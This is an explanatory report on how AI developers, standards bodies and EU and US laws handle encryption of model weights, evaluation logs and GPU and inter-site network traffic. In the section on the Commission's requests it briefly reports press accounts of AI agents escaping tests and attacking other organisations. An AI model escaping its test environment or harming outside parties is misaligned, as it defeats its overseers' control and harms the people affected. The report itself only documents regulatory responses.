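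At SL5, the developer can keep the weights on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB a month may leave by any route, including disks that people carry out. Alternatively, it can put them in a new kind of hardware security module, a sealed device that would run the model and never output the weights. RAND expected developers to use the isolated network for training and the modules for serving customers, but knew of no existing module of this kind. RAND also specifies that the module's casing should meet level 6 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption hardware, although that standard has only four levels.

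The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over details at SL3 and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Confidential computing was an exception and had overwhelming support. The experts therefore agreed more on the SL2 encryption rules than on most measures at higher levels.

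RAND offers the security levels as information and does not certify that anyone meets them. A company that claims to meet SL2 is relying on its own interpretation of the benchmark, including on the question about GPU networks.

### Code, documents and messages

Like weights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper are worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to cover them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They note that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

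A cap on outgoing data does not protect a secret as small as a design document, which might take up 50 KB. A monthly limit of 50 GB would let a million copies through. Developers have to rely more on encryption and access controls for such secrets.

At the second of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require modern, authenticated encryption on every channel that carries these insights, or passwords and keys to the systems that hold them. These channels include source-code systems, code-review tools, chat and administrators' consoles. The channels may not fall back to older or unauthenticated protocols. AWS's default MACsec setting, which can fall back to plaintext, would break that rule on a line carrying source code. They also bar staff from sending sensitive material by text message, personal email or unapproved messaging apps.

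The fourth level, designed to defend against state hackers, adds post-quantum encryption and separate keys for each compartment of secret work. It also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company, because their providers could read the code even though TLS encrypts it in transit.

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people leaking information. Encryption can protect only part of what a company knows, because a researcher can leak a new technique by describing it at a conference dinner.

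### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a standard that companies can follow. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and AI may well automate AI research before anyone reaches it.

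Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft as an overlay, a set of additions to an existing catalogue of security requirements. It is much more explicit than RAND's report about which links to encrypt:

| Link | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Between GPUs or other AI chips that handle the weights | Encryption in hardware; the chips verify each other's identity first |
| From the data's origin to the chip | Encrypted the whole way, so the host computer can't read it |
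| Between sites | Two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers |
| Cables carrying traffic from the weight machines out of the secure area | Hardened or alarmed conduit, even for encrypted traffic |
| Between separate groups of machines that hold weights | No direct network link; large transfers go on encrypted disks |

The two devices between sites guard against a hidden flaw in one supplier's product. If an attacker had a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, the chance of breaking both would be 1%, provided the flaws were independent. Different manufacturers sometimes use the same software components, which would make the figure higher. A second device can also fail and cut the connection, and the draft does not settle how to provide backups for devices that stop all traffic when they fail.

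Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even two encryptors can protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. Their draft therefore requires each group of machines holding weights to stay in one building and large transfers to go by courier. At one delivery a day, the training run described earlier, in which sites exchanged their changes 200 times, would take at least 200 days. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may prove infeasible under these rules.

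The hardware is not ready either. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the server's main processor, but the draft requires the AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the server. The task force published these requirements first because chip makers need years to add such features.

The draft credits security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. None of the three companies has to follow it. A company's own security officer would approve its secure areas, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification is worth much.

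*Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) presents NIST's plan to write overlays for AI based on the same catalogue, SP 800-53. Because federal agencies already use that catalogue, NIST's overlays could reach contractors sooner than a voluntary standard would.

### The standards that auditors use now

Control SC-8 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to protect the confidentiality or integrity, or both, of information it transmits over internal and external networks. One enhancement, SC-8(1), requires encryption, and another, SC-8(5), covers physically protected cables. Most US government standards for data in transit derive from these requirements.

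| Standard | Whom it binds | Rule for data in transit | Can physical protection replace encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | Federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them | Protect it; encrypt it on moderate- and high-impact systems | Under SC-8, yes; SC-8(1) has no exception |
| FedRAMP, Revision 5 | Cloud services that handle federal agencies' data | Protect all of it | Yes |
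| SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Defence contractors that hold controlled government information | Encrypt that information | Yes |
| SP 800-171, Revision 3 | Contractors whose contracts adopt it | Encrypt that information | No exception in the text |
| CMMC, Level 2 | Defence contractors whose contracts specify it | Same as SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Yes |
| ISO 27001 | Companies that choose it or promise it to customers | Set rules for transfers and encryption according to risk | Yes, if the risk assessment supports it |
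| SOC 2 | Companies that choose it or promise it to customers | Protect information during transmission | Possibly, depending on the controls the company describes |

"Controlled" information in these rules means sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of military equipment. A defence contractor that holds such information must follow SP 800-171 if its contract includes the relevant clause, and must pass the requirement on to subcontractors that receive the information.

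CMMC is the US Defense Department's scheme for checking that contractors do what SP 800-171 requires. The department began putting it into contracts in November 2025, at first relying mostly on companies' own assessments. Under its published schedule, many Level 2 contracts will require outside certification from 10 November 2026. Level 1, which covers less sensitive information, does not specifically require encryption in transit.

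These schemes protect the government's data, and a developer's own weights don't become controlled information just because an agency buys access to the model. A company could therefore pass every check on the systems that handle an agency's prompts while training its next model on a separate cluster that no federal auditor visits.

FedRAMP is fairly thorough within its scope. Its Revision 5 guidance gives examples of traffic that needs protection, including traffic between machines, from machines to storage, from load balancers to machines, and from logging tools. Cloud providers' automatic encryption may not cover this traffic. The guidance also notes that many cloud services encrypt only if the customer turns encryption on, and it makes the company seeking approval responsible for checking.

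ISO 27001 and SOC 2 give companies more freedom to choose their controls. Under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a company assesses its risks, chooses controls to match and explains any it leaves out. The standard's current list of controls, from 2022, includes protecting data cables from interception. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on whether a company's controls meet general criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. SOC 2's suggested practice for transmissions covers data that leaves the company's network, so an auditor could approve a company without checking the cables between its GPUs.

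RAND includes some of these standards in its security levels. It calls for the measures in SP 800-171 at SL3, along with CMMC Level 3, which the Defense Department was still finishing in mid-2024. At SL4 it calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest FedRAMP category.

### When a guarded building counts as protection

Older versions of NIST's standards explicitly allowed physical security in place of encryption. Revision 4 of SP 800-53 required encryption during transmission "unless otherwise protected by" physical safeguards that the organisation chose. NIST dropped this phrase from SC-8(1) in 2020, though the basic SC-8 control can still be met by physical means. Similarly, Revision 2 of SP 800-171 accepts "alternative physical safeguards", but the requirement in Revision 3, from 2024, does not mention them.

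NIST has in mind a safeguard stronger than a locked door. Its example is a protected distribution system, which uses hardened pipes or alarms to make it hard to reach a cable unnoticed. Governments use such systems to carry classified information unencrypted.

Suppose a developer serves a federal agency's prompts from an InfiniBand cluster in a guarded hall. The GPUs exchange activations in plaintext, and someone who recorded enough of that traffic might recover what the agency's staff had asked. The result depends on the standard:

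- **FedRAMP** lets the developer rely on physical protection. It requires a hardened or alarmed cable only outside a "controlled access area", where unauthorised people are kept out, escorted or watched. If the whole hall qualifies, the cluster could pass without encryption. A cable to the building next door would need encryption or a hardened route.
- **SP 800-171, Revision 2, and CMMC Level 2** would matter if the prompts contained controlled defence information. An assessor checks that the company has identified its alternative safeguard and put it in place. A locked cage with cameras might satisfy one assessor and not another, because the standard sets no minimum.
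- **SP 800-171, Revision 3** would require encryption. If the Defense Department moves its contractors to this version, some may have to encrypt a network that had passed under the old one.
- **The SL5 draft** would fail the cluster. Ordinary rules for secure government facilities require a protected cable only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues require both protections for weight traffic that leaves the secure area, and encryption between the chips inside it.

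RAND's SL3 relies on SP 800-171, which includes the physical exception, but RAND specifies that any stricter measure from an earlier level, or an equivalent, still applies. SL2's ban on unencrypted channels therefore overrides the exception for weights, if the ban covers GPU networks at all.

The exception makes sense when the people allowed near the cables could read the data anyway. That is roughly true of a developer's own data hall but much less so of a rented one, where the guards let in the landlord's technicians. Guards also can't stop an administrator from copying traffic at a switch.

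A company relying on the exception should therefore be able to say exactly who can enter the hall and who can change the switches. If either group includes people who shouldn't see the data, the building's physical security is not an adequate substitute for encryption.

### What five developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published policies in 2025 on the risks of their most capable models. The table compares these policies with what the companies tell customers. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the 2025 version may not describe its current commitments.

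| Developer | Where it names encryption | What the promise covers | Contractors and clouds | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | As one protection for weights; in transit for customers' data | Weights of models above a risk threshold; customers' data | 2025 policy extended weight protections to partners' systems | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 |
| OpenAI | TLS 1.2 or higher for business data | Business customers' data; separate security controls for high-risk models | TLS to service providers | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for business products |
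| Google DeepMind | Indirectly, by reference to RAND's levels | Weights of models above a risk threshold | Google runs its own cloud and documents its encryption | SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP for Google Cloud |
| Meta | Not in its 2025 framework | Models it rates as high or critical risk | No specific promise known | None known for these promises |
| xAI | Not in its 2025 risk framework | Critical information about its models | No specific promise known | SOC 2 for business services |

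Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to covering weights wherever they went. It listed encryption alongside physical security, access controls and monitoring, and it required the company to document how a model would stay protected in a partner's environment. This requirement matters because Amazon and Google serve Anthropic's models to customers. The policy didn't specify which links Anthropic would encrypt, so it didn't rule out unencrypted traffic between GPUs.

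OpenAI promises to encrypt customers' data in transit with TLS, as described earlier, but is less specific about weights. In 2024 the company called for new hardware that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the GPU. It presented this as a goal for the industry and didn't promise to deploy the hardware by any date.

Google DeepMind recommended security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. A model that could greatly speed up AI research would need SL3, and one that could automate it would need SL4. RAND's measures include encrypted channels at the lower levels and confidential computing at the highest. But the company promised only to be "generally aligned" with those levels, so it could substitute measures it considered equivalent. Google's published account of its data-centre encryption, described earlier, is stronger evidence about its network than this commitment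 is.

Meta promised to protect its riskier models against hacking and theft, but for the most dangerous ones it promised only what was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Encrypting a model's weights would serve no purpose once Meta had published them.

xAI described its goal by the attacker, as RAND does. It aimed to stop a motivated thief who wasn't working for a government from stealing critical information about its models. This sets a lower bar than resisting a state, and outsiders can't tell from it whether xAI encrypts the links between its sites.

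Outside audits reveal less about encryption than the badges on a company's website suggest. An ISO 27001 certificate lists the services it covers but not the network links. A SOC 2 report has more detail, and business customers can usually read it after signing a confidentiality agreement. The details to check are whether the system description includes the GPU network and whether the auditor left out the cloud provider. Auditors often leave out the provider and refer readers to its own report, so a customer who reads only the developer's report may learn nothing about the machines that process its prompts.

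## What the law requires

Developers' promises are mostly too vague to show which links they encrypt. Laws could force them to be more specific, but few laws mention encryption, and those that do usually allow alternatives.

A law can require a company to encrypt its traffic, to have adequate security, or to publish its security practices. A company that leaves a link unencrypted breaks a duty to encrypt. It breaks a duty to have adequate security only if a regulator or court decides that the link needed encryption, and a duty to publish only if it claimed to encrypt the link.

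| Measure | Whom it binds | What it protects | Kind of duty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The model and its physical infrastructure | Adequate security | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Weights that the developer hasn't published | Encryption, but alternatives allowed | Voluntary, since July 2025 |
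| NIS2 | Cloud and data-centre providers, among others | Their networks and services | Adequate security and an encryption policy | Since October 2024, later in some countries |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Companies that handle personal data | Personal data, including in logs | Adequate security, with encryption as an example | Since May 2018 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Unreleased weights | Publish security practices and follow them | Since January 2026 |
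| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish security practices and follow them | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Depends on each company's controls | Voluntary promise | Since September 2026 |

### Article 55 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55(1)(d), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, says the provider must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

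The article doesn't mention encryption or networks. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties, lists model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets by technical means and by controlling access.

"Physical infrastructure" presumably includes the data centre and the cables between its servers. The term may not cover a line leased from a telecom company. But the provider also has to protect the model itself, and that duty should still apply when the weights travel over a leased line.

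These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Until the EU publishes an official technical standard, providers can use a code of practice to show they meet Article 55. The code is therefore the best available guide to what "adequate" means.

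### What the code says about encrypting weights

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks each developer to start by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government. The code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced hackers who have several months and up to €1 million to spend, but no existing access to the company.

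The developer must also consider any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. It decides for itself whether these include foreign intelligence services. If it doesn't expect them, it could leave an operation like the NSA's MUSCULAR out of its plans. A criminal group with €1 million might still reach a roadside cable.

Appendix 4.2 lists protections for unreleased weights, which it calls parameters. Developers are to ensure that the weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". The encryption should have at least 256-bit security, and the keys should be stored in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that prevents ordinary software from copying them.

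The security commitment lasts until the developer offers the weights for public download or securely deletes them. A model that customers already use through an API therefore appears to count as "unreleased".

The rest of the sentence is harder to apply because "always" is in tension with "as appropriate", and it isn't clear whether "as appropriate" applies to transport or only to storage. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for managing the risk. A developer might argue that encryption isn't necessary between two racks in a guarded hall, but that argument would be much weaker for a cable that runs under public roads.

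The 256-bit figure is also a problem if read literally, because ordinary TLS would fail to meet it even with the AES-256 cipher. With 256-bit security, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ guesses to break the encryption. AES-256 meets that standard, but a TLS connection is only as strong as its key exchange, and the elliptic curves that most TLS connections use provide about 128 bits. The drafters probably meant 256-bit keys, which are easy to find in current equipment.

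The rule about key storage favours encrypting the file before sending it, because a server's TPM can protect the file's key, while routers and network cards may keep their session keys outside a TPM.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers GPU clusters, where servers constantly exchange shares of the weights. The code calls for encryption if this exchange counts as transport, but if it counts as use, a separate item calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". RAND's SL2 rule on unencrypted channels is unclear on the same point.

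### Ways around the encryption rule

A signatory can replace a measure in Appendix 4.2 with another protection that achieves the same objective, in this case preventing unauthorised access to weights during transport. For example, a developer could propose guards and alarmed conduit instead of encryption for the cables in its own data hall. It would have to justify the substitution in its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

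The developer can also phase in protections as its models become more capable. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, more closed models will qualify for this exemption. The exemption makes sense for the risk of misuse, since a thief could download the better model instead, but the developer may still have commercial reasons to encrypt.

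Under the code, the Model Report must describe the developer's security measures and how far they follow relevant guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights. The AI Office might therefore learn which links a developer leaves unencrypted. The public probably won't, because developers have to publish at most a summary and can remove details that would help an attacker.

The code says much less about protecting evaluation data. Outside evaluators must have "appropriate" information security, and developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission. Encryption can't enforce this restriction on developers. Each Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers can send the report to the AI Office over a secure channel that the office specifies.

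### Who has signed and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers encryption. Meta had not signed, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also noted. No Chinese developer appeared on the list.

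Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. Meta, which hasn't signed, has the same legal duty as OpenAI to secure its most powerful models, but it has to show separately that its security is adequate.

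The code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. Following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. In its FAQ, the Commission said that companies might need time to put the security measures in place, and that it wouldn't necessarily treat a delay as a broken commitment. That allowance was reasonable in 2025 for a measure such as confidential computing, but it is a weak reason for leaving a dedicated line unencrypted when MACsec or IPsec is already available.

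### The Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order them to change their practices and fine them. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of a company's annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers in their dealings with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the earlier date is almost certainly right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the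 requests on 26 August.

The Commission sent some of the requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking about their cybersecurity and the protection of their physical infrastructure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. She didn't name the companies, and neither the questions nor the answers are public. It isn't known whether the Commission asked about encryption between sites or inside clusters.

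If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, but testing a model's abilities wouldn't reveal whether its weights had been sent unencrypted. For that, the Commission would need network diagrams, router settings or a witness. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission can interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A network engineer may be the person most likely to report an unencrypted link.

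The AI Office has limited capacity for such detailed work. It had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and they deal with copyright and many other subjects as well as security. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the office had nowhere near enough staff for the risks.

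Since then the Commission has focused on AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many such incidents had happened and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

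Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January. Officially, it had only requested information. None of these reports involves a wiretap or an unencrypted link.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The same incidents raised a legal question about unreleased weights, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers often copy a new model between sites during this period, when its weights may be at their most valuable.

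Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the rules leave a gap here. The Commission disagrees, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. Another official gave a narrower interpretation in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

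Both statements concern what happens after something goes wrong, and neither clearly obliges a developer to encrypt a link before anyone has tapped it. The Commission's interpretation has also not yet been tested in court, and Punto Informatico expects it may lead to the first legal disputes with the companies.

The code covers unreleased models more clearly than the Act does. It asks signatories to protect their models through the whole life cycle, including development before release, and its encryption rule is specifically about unreleased weights. A signatory may therefore have promised more than the Act requires. But the Commission can impose fines only for breaking the Act, so a company that breaks its promise about a model still in testing might face no consequence except losing the Commission's trust.

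### Cloud and data-centre providers under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive sets security rules for companies in important industries, including the cloud services, data centres and telecom networks that host and carry model weights. Each EU country puts the directive into national law. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including policies on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption.

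Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds details for cloud and data-centre providers. A provider must classify its assets, assess the risks and write a policy on encryption. The policy must set the type and strength of protection for data in storage and in transit, name the approved protocols, and explain how the provider creates, distributes, replaces and destroys keys.

This duty requires a provider to decide how it will use encryption and then carry out that decision. A provider could decide not to encrypt traffic inside a guarded hall, but it would need a risk assessment to support this. The national authority can ask to see the policy, but customers usually can't. If a GPU cloud provider doesn't disclose whether it encrypts the links between its data centres, a request from the authority may be the most direct way for anyone outside the company to find out.

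Training AI models doesn't by itself bring a company under NIS2. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider, since the directive's definition includes some software services. Developers that also rent out computing power would find it harder to argue that they aren't cloud providers.

### Personal data in logs

Logs are more likely than weights to contain personal data, such as a user's name, address or medical history. When they do, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, including to companies outside Europe that offer services to people there.

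Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk" and lists encryption as one measure to use "as appropriate". Companies must consider the available technology, its cost and the harm a leak could do. They must give particular weight to the risk of unauthorised access to data they transmit.

TLS adds little overhead and is nearly universal, so sending customers' conversations across the internet without it would be hard to justify. The case for encrypting traffic between GPUs is less clear. A regulator could reasonably accept physical security instead of encryption in a developer's own building, but might not in a shared facility.

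The duty applies to both the company that decides why and how to use the data (the controller) and any contractor that handles it on that company's behalf (the processor). Their contract must require the processor to take the measures in Article 32. The maximum fine for breaking that article is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

A controller normally has to tell the people affected if a breach puts them at high risk. It doesn't have to if encryption made the data unreadable to whoever obtained it.

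### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

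California's law covers a model as soon as training starts, even if no customer ever uses it, and the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using the model internally. The law therefore covers weights that are still being tested much more clearly than EU law does.

The law requires a company to describe its security practices but sets no minimum standard for them. The company can remove details from the published framework to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity. It could satisfy the law by writing only that it uses "industry-standard protections", without mentioning any network link.

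A specific framework also carries more legal risk than a vague one. If a company's framework promises to encrypt weights on every link and an engineer leaves MACsec off, the company has failed to follow its own framework. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each such violation. If the company had promised only "strong security", a violation would be harder to prove. A careful lawyer might therefore advise the vaguer wording, which would make the law less useful to anyone comparing developers.

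SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovered a wiretap on its fibre might not have to report it under this law.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It has a similar revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish a framework. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 summary from Mondaq, and WXXI News reported that developers must register from November 2026. Neither state requires an outside audit of the developer's network.

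Audits could make up for vague frameworks, but only if the auditor examines the network links. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will flag an unencrypted link only if the framework promised encryption. Judging whether the security was adequate would require the auditor to check how the weights are transmitted. For developers under Illinois's SB 315, the points to look for in any audit requirement are whether it covers the adequacy of security or only compliance with the framework, and whether the auditor may inspect clusters that run in someone else's cloud.

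### Federal measures

No general federal law requires AI developers to encrypt weights. The closest attempt was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it made some permissions for foreign data centres conditional on security measures comparable to FedRAMP High. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

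The general export rules still give companies a reason to encrypt. Sending controlled but unclassified technology abroad doesn't count as an export if the data stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption is strong enough, and nobody in between has the means to decrypt it. The sender also can't deliberately store the data in certain countries, such as China or Russia. A line protected only by MACsec would probably not qualify if another company's router decrypts the traffic along the way.

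How much this helps with weights depends on whether the US government controls the model's export, which it can still do case by case. The New Indian Express reported that US export control orders had delayed the EU's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model by months.

Federal consumer law applies to promises about encryption. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission accused Zoom of misleading users by advertising end-to-end encryption when it held keys that could decrypt their meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to set up a security programme. An AI company that told business customers it encrypted their data everywhere could face a similar accusation if their prompts crossed part of its network in plaintext. Most developers' published statements cover only the connection between the customer and the company.

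On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit. An auditor appointed under it could examine network encryption, but no reporting on the accord suggests that this is required.

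### The UK and China

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The government had promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems, but its September 2026 AI update listed no bill to create them. Two older laws do impose duties. The UK kept Article 32 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its 2018 network security regulations require cloud providers to manage risks to their systems.

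China's laws refer to encryption more directly. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to classify their data and to use measures such as backup and encryption for important data. The Personal Information Protection Law lists encryption among the technical measures that companies should take. Neither law is specifically about model weights, but the Cybersecurity Law's rule would cover them if the company or the authorities classified them as important data.

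### One transfer of weights and one batch of logs

Suppose a Californian developer with annual sales of $20 billion has signed the EU code and already sells models in Europe. It is still testing a new model, and copies the weights over a dedicated line to a cloud region in Germany. MACsec is off, and nobody has encrypted the weights file. The developer also sends evaluation logs over plain HTTP to a contractor in France that grades the model's answers. Some of the test prompts came from real users' conversations.

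| Rule | What it applies to | Who is responsible | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The weights | Developer | Whether its framework promised encryption |
| EU code | The weights | Developer | Whether it has an acceptable alternative |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The weights, once the model is on the EU market | Developer | Whether the duty starts during testing |
| NIS2 | The cloud provider's network | Cloud provider | Whether it must act when a customer leaves encryption off |
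| GDPR, Article 32 | The logs | Developer and contractor | Whether removing names would take the logs outside the law |

SB 53 fits the transfer of weights best, because it covers unreleased models and this developer is well above the revenue threshold. The developer's liability depends on what it published. The same question would arise under the RAISE Act from January 2027 if the developer also operates in New York.

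The developer has more difficulty with the EU code. It could argue that a private line is an alternative to encryption, but an alternative has to prevent unauthorised access during transport, and a private line doesn't. Encrypting the file would have met the objective, even with MACsec off.

The hardest question is whether the developer has also broken Article 55. The model isn't on the market and hasn't escaped. If a thief copied the weights and used them to attack European companies, the Commission could argue that the developer had lost control of the model. The developer would answer that the testing exclusion protected it when it sent the file. Once it sells the model in Europe, it loses that defence, and the next copy it sends over the same connection falls under Article 55.

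A regulator would probably not blame the cloud provider for the unencrypted line, since the provider offered MACsec and the customer didn't turn it on. The provider is still responsible for its own routers and the data centre network behind them. It would be in a weaker position if its documents had led the customer to believe that the line was encrypted.

Both companies probably broke Article 32 when they transferred the logs. The developer chose to send personal data without TLS, and the contractor ran a server that accepted it. This can be a violation even if no one intercepted the data, because the article requires adequate security in advance.

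If the developer had removed every trace of real people from the logs, the GDPR would no longer apply to them. Deleting names might not be enough, since other details in a conversation can identify someone. The anonymous logs could still show how to get past the model's safeguards, which could make them more dangerous than many personal records. Yet none of the European rules described here specifically requires encryption for anonymous logs. The code's encryption rule covers only weights, so the developer would have to require encryption in its contract with the grading company.

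The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the GDPR gives controllers 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data. Both deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the breach. If someone passively tapped both connections, this developer would see no sign of it, so the deadlines might never start.
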